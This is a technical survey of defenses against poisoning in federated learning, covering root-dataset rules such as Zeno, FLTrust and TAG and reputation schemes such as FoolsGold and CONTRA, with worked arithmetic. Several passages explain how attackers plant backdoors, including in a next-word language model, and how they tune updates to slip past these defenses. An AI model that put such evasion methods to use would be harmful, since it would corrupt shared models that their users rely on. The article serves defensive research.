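# Trusted reference data and client reputation as defenses against poisoning in federated learning

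## Federated learning, poisoning and the idea of a trust anchor

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, who may be a million phone users or a dozen hospitals. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which merges them into the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for data too private or too large to upload, such as everything a person types on a phone. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalization of Apple's Siri and credit rating at the bank WeBank.

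The training data stays with the clients, so the server cannot inspect it, and a client can send back changes meant to damage the model. The usual defenses compare the clients with one another and give less weight to those that differ from the rest, which works as long as most clients are honest. Other defenses do not assume an honest majority and rely instead on a small clean dataset that the server keeps, or on each client's record from earlier rounds.

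### One round, and how one client can take it over

Training proceeds in rounds of four steps.

1. The server picks some clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (its parameters).
2. Each of these clients trains the model further on its own data.
3. Each client subtracts the model it received from the model it ended with, and returns the difference. This is its update.
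4. The server combines the updates by a formula, the aggregation rule, and adds the result to the shared model.

Federated Averaging, the rule McMahan and colleagues proposed, is a weighted average in which a client with 300 examples counts three times as much as one with 100. The number of clients varies widely. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-device" training, where 50 to 5,000 phones typically take part in a round out of a population of millions or billions, from "cross-silo" training among some 2 to 100 organisations.

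Any single client can control the result of a plain average. Suppose ten clients have equal weight and the model has a single parameter. Nine honest clients send updates of about 1 each, which add up to 9. The tenth wants an average of −5, which requires a total of −50, so it sends −59. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that under any weighted sum with non-zero weights, one malicious client can make the server's result equal any vector it likes. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant who may do anything.) To hit the target exactly, the attacker must know what the others sent, but a rough guess gets close. If it guesses that the honest total is 8, it sends −58 and the average is −4.9.

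The proof allows updates of any size. If the server shrank every update longer than 2 to a length of 2, the −59 would become −2 and the average would be 0.7, which is reduced but still in the right direction. This defense is called norm-bounding, and it needs the least computation of the defenses. It limits the size of each client's update but doesn't change its direction.

### Ways of poisoning a model

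A malicious client can poison its training data or the update it sends. In data poisoning, the client corrupts its training examples and then trains as instructed. The standard example is label flipping, where a client holding pictures of handwritten digits relabels every 0 as 9, every 1 as 8 and so on. In model poisoning, the client manipulates the update directly, as the sender of −59 did. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) point out in *FLTrust* that model poisoning is the more general of the two, since an attacker can always compute the update that corrupted data would produce and send that.

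Model poisoning, in which attackers manipulate the updates they send, is stronger than data poisoning, in which they only corrupt their training data. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the term "model poisoning", tested both on a next-word prediction task with 80,000 participants. The goal was to make the model complete certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. Eight participants who manipulated their updates got the chosen word half the time. Attackers who only corrupted their data needed 400 participants for the same result.

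That word-prediction attack is a backdoor, meaning the model gives the attacker's answer when a trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise. An untargeted attack tries to make the model wrong on inputs in general, so a server that tests the model on held-out examples will see accuracy fall. The same test reveals little if the model's only fault is classifying cars with a racing stripe as birds. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one attacker selected in one round was enough to bring a backdoor to 100% accuracy. They also showed that an attacker can include evading detection in its training objective, so that the model it submits carries the backdoor but looks ordinary to a detector.

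### The honest-majority assumption

The median is the natural replacement for the average. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two such rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean discards an equal share of the highest and lowest values, less than half at each end, and averages the rest. Krum, designed by Blanchard and colleagues, works on whole updates and picks the one closest to its nearest neighbours.

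*FedRAD* (2021) illustrates the median's advantage with ten clients whose models output the scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Attackers add 1,000 to their scores, starting with the highest-scoring clients. The first three rows below come from that illustration, and the last two extend the arithmetic past the point where half the clients are attackers.

| Attackers among ten clients | Average | Median |
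|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 103 | 3 |
| 4 | 403 | 3 |
| 5 | 503 | 503 |
| 6 | 603 | 1,003 |

With up to four attackers among the ten clients, the median does not move. When six collude, it falls among their values and is further from the truth than the average it replaced. The server receives six values a little above 1,000 and four values of 1 or 2, so the median, working as designed, treats the four honest clients as outliers.

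The honest-majority assumption is that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Some aggregation rules need a stricter limit. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where n is the number of clients and f the number of malicious ones, so with ten clients, it covers at most three malicious ones.

No formula of this kind can escape the limit. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule by the squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates, divided by the variance of the honest updates. With n clients and f attackers, it takes the worst case over every group of n − f clients, because the server cannot tell which group is honest. The ratio can stay finite only if n > 2f, and even then it is at least f/(n − 2f). For ten clients, that minimum is 1/8 with one attacker, 3/4 with three and 2 with four, so protection is already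 poor before the attackers reach half. The minimum squared error is this ratio times the honest clients' variance, so an attacker has more room when honest clients differ more among themselves.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that the literature exaggerates the threat from malicious clients. Controlling even a quarter of the clients of an app like Gboard, let alone a majority, would mean controlling 250 million phones, since it has about a billion installations. At the shares of malicious clients the paper considers practical, plain averaging held up far better than the proof about a single attacker suggests. On a handwriting task, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, and model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it to 73.4%. Sampling probably explains part of the gap between the proof and these results. If 50 clients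 take part in each round, an attacker with 0.01% of the population takes part in about one round in 200. With simple defenses such as norm-bounding, attacks by 1% of clients mostly lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

These results weaken the case for elaborate defenses against untargeted attacks on very large systems, but the study did not examine backdoors. The figure of 250 million also assumes that the attacker must take over real phones, whereas the attacker that Cao and colleagues consider may inject fake clients. In a federation of ten companies, a malicious majority would require only six companies to collude. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely there too, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software, but no aggregation rule provides those safeguards.

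### Honest clients who look like attackers

An honest majority of clients is not enough to prevent poisoning if the honest clients send very different updates. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client datasets are usually non-IID because, for example, each phone holds one person's words and pictures. McMahan and colleagues allow for the case in which a model's error on one client's data is an arbitrarily bad approximation of its error on all clients' data. Yin and colleagues' guarantees for the median and trimmed mean assume that all clients draw from one distribution.

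Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, use a simple example to show how the median can fail when clients' data differ. An odd number of clients hold +1 and −1 in alternation. Their mean is close to 0, but the median has to be +1 or −1, so it matches only about half of the clients. The median also failed when they trained a digit classifier on 20 clients, none of them malicious, with some digits much rarer than others. It reached 97.7% accuracy when all clients had a similar mix of digits and 80.4% when they did not, while plain averaging scored about 98.8% both times. They report that models trained with the rules that failed had learned only the two or three most common digits.

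A client with many examples of a rare digit sends an update far from the rest because its data are different. An attacker's update may lie just as far away, so distance alone cannot distinguish the two. *FedRAD* reports that two existing defenses blocked some healthy clients in trials with very uneven data and no attackers, leaving less data for training.

Malicious updates can also look honest. Karimireddy and colleagues devised an attack in which malicious clients copy the update of one honest client. No filter can catch them, because each copy is a legitimate update. The attack does harm by counting one client's data several times. With 5 copiers among 25 clients, median aggregation scored 90.8% when clients had similar data and 64.3% when their data differed.

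Their remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups before applying the median to the group averages. Groups of size s reduce the variance by a factor of s, but one malicious client spoils its whole group, so the share of bad inputs can rise by the same factor. With groups of two, the median tolerates just under a quarter of clients being malicious, down from just under half. *Giskard* (2026) found that a median remained competitive with other robust rules when clients differed moderately, even against attackers who could see every honest update. Median-type rules therefore need a majority of clients who are honest and fairly alike.

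### Trust anchors

All these rules judge clients by comparing them with other clients. Cao and colleagues trace their weakness to the lack of a "root of trust", without which any client might be malicious as far as the server can tell. In computer security, the missing piece is called a *trust anchor*, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes as an authoritative entity "for which trust is assumed". The usual example is a root certificate. When a browser checks a website's identity, it follows a chain in which each certificate is signed by a higher authority, until it reaches a root certificate that has signed itself. Since that last signature proves nothing, the browser accepts the root only because the browser's makers put it there. NIST adds that the security of the whole check depends on the authenticity and integrity of that one certificate. The OPC Foundation,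 a standards body for industrial automation, notes in its definition that a dataset needs extra protection against manipulation, such as storage in a shielded location, before it can count as an anchor.

In federated learning, a trust anchor is likewise something the server assumes to be trustworthy and uses to decide how far to trust clients. One candidate is the root dataset, a small set of examples that the server holds. The server trains the current model on it to get a reference update, and FLTrust, the best-known rule of this kind, weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the reference update. The advantage is that the number of honest clients no longer determines whether the defense works. *RSA* (2018) already noted that scoring schemes with additional data can learn efficiently when only one client is honest, but that such data may not be available.

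A root dataset has to meet four conditions. It must be clean, and Cao and colleagues concede that it could be poisoned by an insider or when collected from the internet, and that their method may then fail. It must represent the clients' data as a whole, or the reference update will point the wrong way and the server will give less weight to honest clients whose updates differ from it. This condition is in tension with the reasons for using federated learning, which McMahan and colleagues recommend for tasks where data on devices differ from anything in the data center, as chat messages differ from Wikipedia. Someone must also protect the dataset from tampering for as long as the server relies on it. Finally, it must stay current, because users keep adding and deleting data and, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe, federated models keep learning throughout their deployment.

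The other possible trust anchor is the client's record. The server keeps a reputation score for each client, which rises or falls with the client's conduct and sets the weight of its next update. This requires clients to have stable identities. Organisations can meet this requirement because each has a name and may take part in every round. But according to Avent and colleagues, cross-device systems, such as those that train on phones, use no client identifiers, and a given device will probably take part in a task only once. The server therefore has no identity to attach a score to, and probably no later round in which to use it. An attacker who can register new clients at will can also escape a bad reputation by returning under another name.

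For reputation to work, past conduct must also predict future conduct. The analysis by Karimireddy and colleagues assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout training, in which case a client's record is good evidence of whether to trust it. The attacker that Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe can change its behaviour from round to round and needs only one round to plant a backdoor, so its record may be clean until it attacks. Conversely, an honest client with unusual data can build up a bad record, because its score can drop each time it looks like an outlier.

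Both anchors require the server to evaluate each update individually. Secure aggregation prevents this because it uses cryptography to let the server learn only the combined result, unless the evaluation runs inside the encrypted computation, as *Giskard* does for the median.

A server with a trust anchor still relies on an assumption it cannot derive from the clients' updates. It relies on the quality of a few hundred reference examples or the consistency of a client's behaviour, rather than on the honesty of most clients. Proofs take this assumption as given and work out what follows. In experiments, researchers can deliberately break it, with skewed or corrupted reference data or with clients that behave well until they benefit from misbehaving, and measure the damage. Whether the assumption holds in a working system depends on who collected the data, who can alter them and who controls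 each client identity, which can be established only by examining how the system is used in practice.

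## How server-held data is used to weigh client updates

A server that holds clean examples can apply a client's update to the model and check whether the model then does better or worse on those examples, as Zeno and the rejection rules described below do. It can also train on the examples and compare the resulting update with each client's, as FLTrust does.

An example with two parameters and five clients shows how the designs differ. The model starts at (0, 0). The server uses its own examples to measure the model's loss, the number that training tries to lower. In this example, the loss is the squared distance from the model to the point (30, 40), divided by 20, so it starts at 125. One step of training on the server's data moves the model by (3, 4). Three honest clients send (6, 8), (4, 3) and (−4, 3). The client that sends (−4, 3) has unusual data, and its update moves the second parameter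 in the same direction as the other honest updates but the first in the opposite direction. Two attackers send (−30, −40) and (40, −20). The plain average of the five updates is (3.2, −9.2), which raises the loss to about 157.

### Zeno: the effect of an update on the loss

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, rank updates by how much each would lower the server's loss. In their setting a client sends a gradient, the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and the server moves the model the opposite way. The score of a gradient u is

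score(u) = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

where x is the current model, γ the learning rate (the size of the step), f the loss on the server's sample, ‖u‖ the length of u and ρ a small positive constant. The first two terms give the estimated fall in loss, and the last is a penalty on size. Each round has four steps.

1. The server waits until all m clients have sent their updates.
2. It draws a fresh sample of examples.
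3. It computes every client's score on that sample.
4. It discards the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the other m − b.

The server draws the sample only after the updates arrive, so an attacker may know what kind of data to expect but cannot tailor an update to the particular examples. The sample can be tiny. Xie and colleagues used four images per round in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

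The table applies the formula to the five clients, with γ = 1 and ρ = 0.01. It lists the updates as changes to add to the model, so their signs are opposite to those of Zeno's gradients.

| Sender | Update | Fall in loss | Size penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (6, 8) | 45 | 1 | 44 |
| Honest | (4, 3) | 22.75 | 0.25 | 22.5 |
| Honest | (−4, 3) | −1.25 | 0.25 | −1.5 |
| Attacker | (40, −20) | −60 | 20 | −80 |
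| Attacker | (−30, −40) | −375 | 25 | −400 |

With b = 2, the server discards both attackers' updates, and the average is (2, 4.67). Zeno uses only the ranking, so the client that sent (−4, 3) keeps a full third of the weight even though its update alone would slightly raise the loss. The outcome depends heavily on b. With b = 1, the server includes the update (40, −20), and the average becomes (11.5, −1.5), which moves the second parameter the wrong way. With b = 3, the server also discards the unusual honest client's update.

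Zeno therefore needs b to be at least the number of malicious clients. The server then keeps no more updates than there are honest clients, so it keeps a malicious update only if that update scores at least as well as an honest one it discarded. This holds even when only one client is honest, so Zeno does not need an honest majority. The server must still guess how many clients are malicious, and if the guess is too high, it discards honest updates.

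Xie and colleagues include the size penalty because a harmful update does less damage when it is small, and good updates can cancel it more easily. They warn that a large ρ makes the score less sensitive to the loss. In the example, raising ρ to 0.5 lowers the score of (6, 8) to −5. An attacker's tiny harmful update of (−0.3, −0.4) then ranks above it, with a score of about −2.6.

The method also assumes that the server's sample represents all the training data. Xie and colleagues extend it to clients with different data, using the example of volunteer computing, where a coordinator holds the full dataset and hands out pieces of it. Few federated servers hold the full dataset.

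### Rejecting clients that make the combined model worse

Zeno tests each update on its own, whereas Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, measured each client's effect on the combined model. They adapted two defenses that remove bad examples from an ordinary training set. For each client, the server runs its aggregation rule twice, once with the client and once without, and tests both resulting models on a small validation set. Error-rate-based rejection compares the two models' error rates, and loss-based rejection compares their losses. The server removes the c clients whose inclusion raises the error rate or loss the most, then combines the remaining updates with a rule such as Krum or the median. A third version removes every client that either test would remove. Like Zeno's b, the number c has to be an upper bound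 on the number of attackers.

Fang and colleagues tested these defenses on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a validation set of 100 examples. The attackers knew which kind of rule they faced. Without an attack, the error rate was between 12% and 14% for all three rules.

| Aggregation rule | Error under attack | With error-based rejection | With loss-based rejection | With both |
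|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |

Rejecting clients by loss worked better than rejecting them by error rate, probably because loss reflects smaller changes. The error rate on 100 examples can change only in steps of one percentage point, so adding or removing one client in 100 will often leave it unchanged. Error-based rejection made the median worse than no defense. Fang and colleagues attribute such cases to the removal of honest clients.

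Neither test protected Krum, probably because Krum adopts a single client's model and the attack on it has the malicious clients send very similar models. If the server leaves out one of these models, Krum can pick another that is almost the same, so the combined model hardly changes and the omitted client looks harmless.

Attackers can hide one another in the five-client example too, even though their updates are very different. With the plain average as the underlying rule (for simple arithmetic) and c = 2, including (−30, −40) raises the loss by 54, so the server removes that client. Including (40, −20) lowers the loss by 16, because it offsets part of the damage done by (−30, −40). Including the honest (−4, 3) lowers the loss by only 11, so the server removes that client as well. The remaining updates, (6, 8), (4, 3) and (40, −20), have an average of (16.67, −3). Zeno, using the same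 loss and guess of two attackers, removed both attackers because it scored each update separately.

### FLTrust: the direction of an update

FLTrust does not need to know how many clients are malicious, and it does not remove a fixed number of clients. Cao and colleagues use a root dataset of 100 examples by default.

1. The clients train the current model as usual and return their updates g₁, g₂ and so on.
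2. Meanwhile the server trains the same model on the root dataset, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate. The change is the reference update, g₀.
3. The server computes the cosine of the angle between each client's update and the reference: the sum of the products of their matching parameters, divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.
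4. The client's trust score is max(0, cosine), so any update at a right angle or more to the reference gets zero.
5. The server rescales every client's update to the length of the reference, multiplying gᵢ by ‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖.
6. It takes the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, and adds it to the model, multiplied by a global learning rate.

In the example the reference is (3, 4), which has length 5.

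| Sender | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | (3, 4) | 47% |
| Honest | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) | 45% |
| Honest | (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | (−4, 3) | 0% |
| Attacker | (−30, −40) | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) | 0% |
| Attacker | (40, −20) | 0.18 | 0.18 | (4.47, −2.24) | 8% |

For the first parameter, the weighted sum is 1 × 3 + 0.96 × 4 + 0.18 × 4.47, or about 7.64. Dividing by the sum of the scores, 2.14, gives 3.57. The same calculation for the second parameter gives 3.03. The model moves by (3.57, 3.03), and the loss falls from 125 to 103, whereas the plain average would have raised it to 157.

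The server uses a trust score because an attacker can send an update in any direction, and without a reference the server cannot tell which direction is right. It sets negative scores to zero because it divides by the sum of the scores. A negative score would reverse an opposing update, but it would also reduce that sum. If the sender of (−30, −40) kept its score of −1, the sum would fall from 2.14 to 1.14 and the result would grow to (9.3, 9.2). A second client sending the same update would reduce the sum to 0.14 and increase the result to about (98, 104). With a third, the sum would be negative and the model would move backwards, by about (−19, −21). When Cao and colleagues removed this step in a test on handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 5% to 28% with no attackers, and to 90% or more under every attack they tried.

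Rescaling prevents a client from gaining influence by sending a longer update. The cosine depends only on direction, so an attacker could send (400, −200) instead of (40, −20) and keep the same trust score. Without rescaling, the combined update would then be about (38, −12). In the digit test, an attack that relies on inflated updates drove the error rate to 94% when the server skipped rescaling.

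Rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, so lengthening them reduces the influence of malicious ones. Their evidence that lengthening helps is weak, because a version that only shortened long updates had error rates within about one percentage point of the full method's.

The server uses the reference to set the clients' scores and the length of their updates, but leaves it out of the average. Its cosine with itself is 1, so it would always get the highest possible score. In the example it would take 32% of the weight, a share no client could exceed, even though it comes from a small dataset that may not resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues say they exclude it because it would dilute the honest clients' updates. When they included it in the digit test, the error rate without attacks rose from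 5% to 7%, as expected from dilution. Under an attack designed against FLTrust, the error rate rose from 6% to 94%. Dilution does not explain this rise, since adding the reference also lowers the attackers' share of the weight in any single round (from 8% to 6% in the example). Training on the root dataset alone gave an error rate of 21%, so the clients contribute something the server's own data cannot.

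Together, these steps limit what any number of attackers can do in one round. Every update with a positive score is less than 90 degrees from the reference, so their weighted average is too. These updates all have the reference's length, so the average cannot be longer than the reference. The angle limit also applies to honest clients, so if the reference points the wrong way, they cannot turn the average 90 degrees or more away from it, however many of them agree. If no client has a positive score, the formula divides by zero, so the server needs a separate rule for that round.

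### Honest clients at right angles, attackers at acute ones

FLTrust gave no weight to the client that sent (−4, 3). Its update is at a right angle to the reference, so a very small step along it would neither raise nor lower the server's loss. Such an update may carry information that the root dataset lacks, such as how to recognise a digit that is rare elsewhere, but it gets the same trust score of zero as the direct reversal (−30, −40). The median of the five updates, (4, 3), also passes over this client, but FLTrust would do so no matter how many other clients agreed with it. If all the honest clients had data like this, they would all score zero.

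The sender of (40, −20), however, kept 8% of the weight. Its update is at about 80 degrees to the reference, so it pushes the model mostly sideways but also slightly in the right direction. An attacker can do more damage by sending an update closer to the reference direction. At an angle θ, the trust score is cos θ and the sideways part of the rescaled update is proportional to sin θ. When many other clients share the weight, the sideways push on the model is therefore roughly proportional to cos θ × sin θ, which is greatest at 45 degrees. If the attacker in the example sends (7, 1), which is at 45 degrees to the reference, its trust score rises from 0.18 to 0.71 and its share of the weight from 8% to 27%. Without this attacker, the result would be (3.49, 3.51). Sending (40, −20) shifts it to (3.57, 3.03), while the much shorter (7, 1) shifts it to (3.88, 2.77).

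An attacker can benefit without calculating any angles. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust against malicious clients who had poisoned only part of their data. In the backdoor attack, 80% of each malicious client's data was clean, and in the label-flipping attack, at least 64% was. Training on mostly clean data produces an update that mostly agrees with the reference, and these clients got trust scores of 0.23 to 0.25. With 30% of clients malicious, FLTrust cut their share of the weight from 34.3% under plain averaging to 18.2%, and with half of them malicious, from 50.1% to 26.6%. This slowed the backdoor substantially but did not eliminate it. FLTrust gives each update a single score, so the poisoned part of an update gets the same weight as the clean part.

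### Later changes to the recipe

Later designs keep the server's dataset but use it differently. One is meant to include honest clients that FLTrust gives zero weight, another to detect backdoors that the angle between client and server updates doesn't reveal, and a third to work with fewer real examples.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, object that setting scores to zero discards honest updates that merely reflect unusual data. Clients' models drift apart when they train on different data, and the rule they propose, BR-DRAG, corrects the drift by bending each update towards the reference. The server first rescales the update to the reference's length, as in FLTrust. It then computes λ = c(1 − cosine), where c is a setting between 0 and 1, and replaces the update with

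(1 − λ) × rescaled update + λ × reference.

The server leaves an update unchanged (λ = 0) if it agrees with the reference, and mixes in more of the reference the further the update's direction is from it. Finally, the server takes a plain average of the corrected updates.

With c = 0.5, the honest update (−4, 3) becomes (−0.5, 3.5), so the client still influences the average. The attack (40, −20) becomes (3.87, 0.32), and the direct reversal (−30, −40) becomes (3, 4), the reference itself. The average of all five corrected updates is (2.67, 2.97). At this setting, a corrected update's component along the reference is at least half the reference's length, whatever the client sent.

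With this correction, about 39% of the result in the example comes directly from the reference, which FLTrust deliberately left out of its average. BR-DRAG therefore depends more on the root dataset, and Xiao and colleagues use 3,000 examples by default, compared with 100 for FLTrust. The setting c also has to be chosen carefully, because at c = 1 the server would turn a direct reversal of the reference into (9, 12), three times the reference, and an attacker could use this to make the model overshoot. Xiao and colleagues advise raising c as the share of malicious clients grows, so the server again needs an estimate of that share.

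An update that carries a backdoor can match the reference in nearly every respect, so detecting backdoors requires a different comparison. *Trusted Aggregation (TAG)* (Lavond, Cheng and Li, 2024) argues that a backdoor shows more clearly in a model's outputs. A classifier produces one raw score per class for every input. Training a backdoor into the model shifts these scores, most of all for the class the attacker wants it to choose. TAG uses the size of the shift to decide which clients to exclude.

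The server trains the current model on its clean data to get a "trusted user" model. It then runs the old shared model, the trusted model and every client's model on the same clean data. For each class, it measures how far a model's scores have moved from those of the old shared model, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1). The cut-off is the trusted model's largest shift in any class, multiplied by a scaling factor. If the trusted model shifts by at most 0.1 and the factor is 2, the cut-off is 0.2, so the server excludes a client whose model shifts by 0.31 for the class "bird", even if it shifts by only 0.05 for every other class. The server also smooths the cut-off, because an attacker's model could otherwise fall below it by chance in some rounds.

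The factor has to exceed 1 because the most unusual honest client will normally shift the model more than the one trusted user does. Lavond and colleagues show that a factor between 1 and 2 is right on average if honest shifts are spread evenly between zero and some maximum for each class. They concede that this assumption may be unrealistic, and they used 2 on two image datasets and 1.1 on a third. In their experiments, TAG stopped backdoors with up to 40% of the updates malicious, while FLTrust at best delayed them. They also note that models with very different parameters can give similar outputs, so TAG may miss an attacker that a comparison of updates would catch.

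All these methods need clean examples, which may be scarce. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lets the server generate more. In experiments on tables, such as census records for predicting income, the server held 1% of the original training data and added synthetic records amounting to another 4%. The generator, a Gaussian copula, rescales each column to fit a bell curve, measures how the columns vary together, draws new rows with the same correlations and converts them back to the original units.

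Li and colleagues also wanted to catch clients that make the model unfair, for example by swapping the recorded sex of the people in their data. The server trains its reference model with weights that remove the statistical link between the sensitive attribute and the outcome. A client's trust score is then

max(0, cosine) × e^(−τF)

where F is the gap between two groups in how often the client's model correctly gives a positive prediction, and τ sets how severely the server punishes it. With a cosine of 0.8 and τ = 5, a gap of 0.1 gives a trust score of 0.49, and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.07. The server takes a plain average of all updates whose score exceeds a threshold.

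GuardFed's formula omits FLTrust's rescaling, so an update that passes the threshold enters the average at full length. In the five-client example, an attacker could send (300, 400), which is a hundred times as long as the reference but points in the same direction, so its cosine would be 1. The fairness term might catch the resulting model, but if it does not, nothing in the average limits the damage.

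The synthetic records give the server more data but no independent evidence about the clients, because the generator copies the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns from the 1% of real data. A group of people missing from that 1% will also be missing from the synthetic records, and if someone has tampered with the real records, the generator will reproduce the distortion in the synthetic ones.

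## How a client's past behaviour is used to weigh its updates

A server that scores updates only against a root dataset judges each round separately, so it treats a client that scored zero in ten consecutive rounds the same as one that has never scored zero. A reputation system maintains a score for each client across rounds, in three steps.

1. The server judges each participating client's latest behaviour and gives it a mark, s, for example 1 for acceptable and 0 for suspicious.
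2. It combines the mark with the client's stored score, R. A common formula is R(new) = 0.9 × R(old) + 0.1 × s.
3. It uses R to weight the client's updates, to choose who takes part in later rounds, or to exclude clients altogether.

Only the first step brings in evidence, so a reputation depends on the server's standard of good behaviour. Under the formula above, a client's score settles around its average mark. Suppose the server's test flags attackers in 60% of rounds and honest clients in 30%. If the server acted on each round's result alone, it would admit 40% of the malicious updates and reject 30% of the honest ones. The stored scores settle around 0.4 for attackers and 0.7 for honest clients, with typical fluctuations of about 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.55 misjudges only about one client in ten of either kind. Averaging therefore makes a weak test much more useful, but if the test flags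 both groups equally often, their scores settle at the same level and more rounds will not separate them.

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) simulated how clients' reputations depend on the accuracy of the defense that judges them. It drew each round's verdict at random, using the detection and false-alarm rates of several defenses. With one of these defenses, AutoDFL, malicious clients kept reputations of up to about 0.85 when data differed between clients.

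### Clients that resemble one another too closely

FoolsGold treats unusual similarity between clients' updates as the sign of an attack. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) as a defense against sybils, which are multiple clients controlled by one attacker. Sybils pursue the same goal, so their updates tend to be alike, whereas honest clients with different data send different updates. The server adds up all the updates each client has sent so far and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of sums. Before some adjustments, a client's weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. One adjustment protects honest clients that partly resemble a sybil. If an honest client's highest similarity is 0.5, with a sybil whose own highest similarity is 1, the server halves the honest client's similarity to 0.25,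 which raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.75.

The server compares the sums of each client's updates over time because single updates are noisy. Suppose one sybil sends (1, 1) and then (−1, 1), while another sends (−1, 1) and then (1, 1). Their updates are at right angles in each round, so the cosine is 0. Both sums are (0, 2), so the cosine between the sums is 1. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, the 2020 version of the work, adding this history stopped an attack by five sybils that succeeded without it. However, the main experiments did not use the history, so most of FoolsGold's good results came from comparing clients' updates within a single round.

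FoolsGold does not need an honest majority, and it withstood an attack by 990 sybils with only 10 honest clients present. It does need honest clients' updates to differ from one another, which is the opposite of what the median requires. It performs worst against a lone attacker, because it identifies attackers by how similar their updates are to each other.

*CONTRA* (Awan, Luo and Li, 2021) adds an explicit reputation score to this comparison. Every client starts with a score of 1. The server averages a client's few highest cosine similarities, then lowers the client's score by 0.1 if the average exceeds a threshold and raises it by 0.1 otherwise. It rescales the scores so that the highest is always 1. Reputation affects whether the server selects a client, while similarity determines how much weight the client's update gets.

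History is more important in CONTRA because only 10 of the 100 clients take part in each round. With five attackers among the 100, fewer than one round in ten includes two or more of them, so a server that compared only current updates would rarely have a pair of attackers to detect. CONTRA instead compares each participant with the stored sums of all other clients' updates, including those of absent clients. It is still weak against lone attackers. In a test on handwritten digits, a label-flipping attack succeeded on 1.9% of the targeted digits with 20 malicious clients and on 8.43% with only one. Adding a variant of Krum, which looks for outliers, reduced the success rate of the lone attacker to 2.7%.

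### Agreement with server data and the outcome of a round

The server can also base its marks on its own data. Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020), in *BYGARS*, compute a gradient on 250 examples held by the server and take its inner product with each client's gradient (their cosine multiplied by both lengths). The faster of their two methods, ByGARS++, uses the formula

R(new) = (1 − α) × R(old) + α × inner product.

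The setting α shrinks during training, because gradients near the best model point in almost random directions and would otherwise blur the scores.

ByGARS++ starts each client's score at 0 and allows it to become negative. FLTrust excludes updates that point against its reference, whereas ByGARS++ multiplies a reversed gradient by a negative score, which restores its original direction. In a CIFAR-10 test where all eight clients sent reversed gradients, the model trained about as well as it did with no attack.

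This correction works only if attackers keep doing the same thing, as the convergence proof assumes. With α = 0.1 and correct gradients that have length 1 and point in exactly the same direction as the server's, a client that reverses its gradient for ten rounds reaches a score of −0.65. If it then sends correct gradients, the server reverses the next five.

Regatti and colleagues drew the server's examples from the same distribution as the clients' data. ByGARS++ therefore depends on the same conditions as a root dataset, even though it stores the scores. The same is true of the method in *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection. In that method, the server scores clients on at least 1,024 clean samples and can average the scores over past rounds.

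In all these designs, the server needs access to individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) avoids this problem with FPP, a method that judges whole rounds. Nine clients test the latest model on their own data and report its loss. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last accepted model, the server restores the earlier model and multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in the failed round by 0.85. Otherwise, it multiplies their reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. Clients with better reputations are more likely to be among the next nine, and the six clients in that group with the highest losses train the model.

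An honest client loses reputation whenever it shares a failed round with an attacker, so the method works only if honest clients also take part in enough successful rounds. At these settings, a client's score falls in the long run only if more than about 53% of its rounds fail. If the server picks six of 12 clients at random and a single attacker ruins every round it joins, an honest client shares 45% of its rounds with the attacker, and its score recovers. With two attackers, 73% of an honest client's rounds include at least one of them, so honest clients would at first lose reputation too, though more slowly than the attackers. Assumpcao and Villas tested one attacker among 12 clients. The attacker's reputation stayed around 0.05, while honest clients kept at least 0.85.

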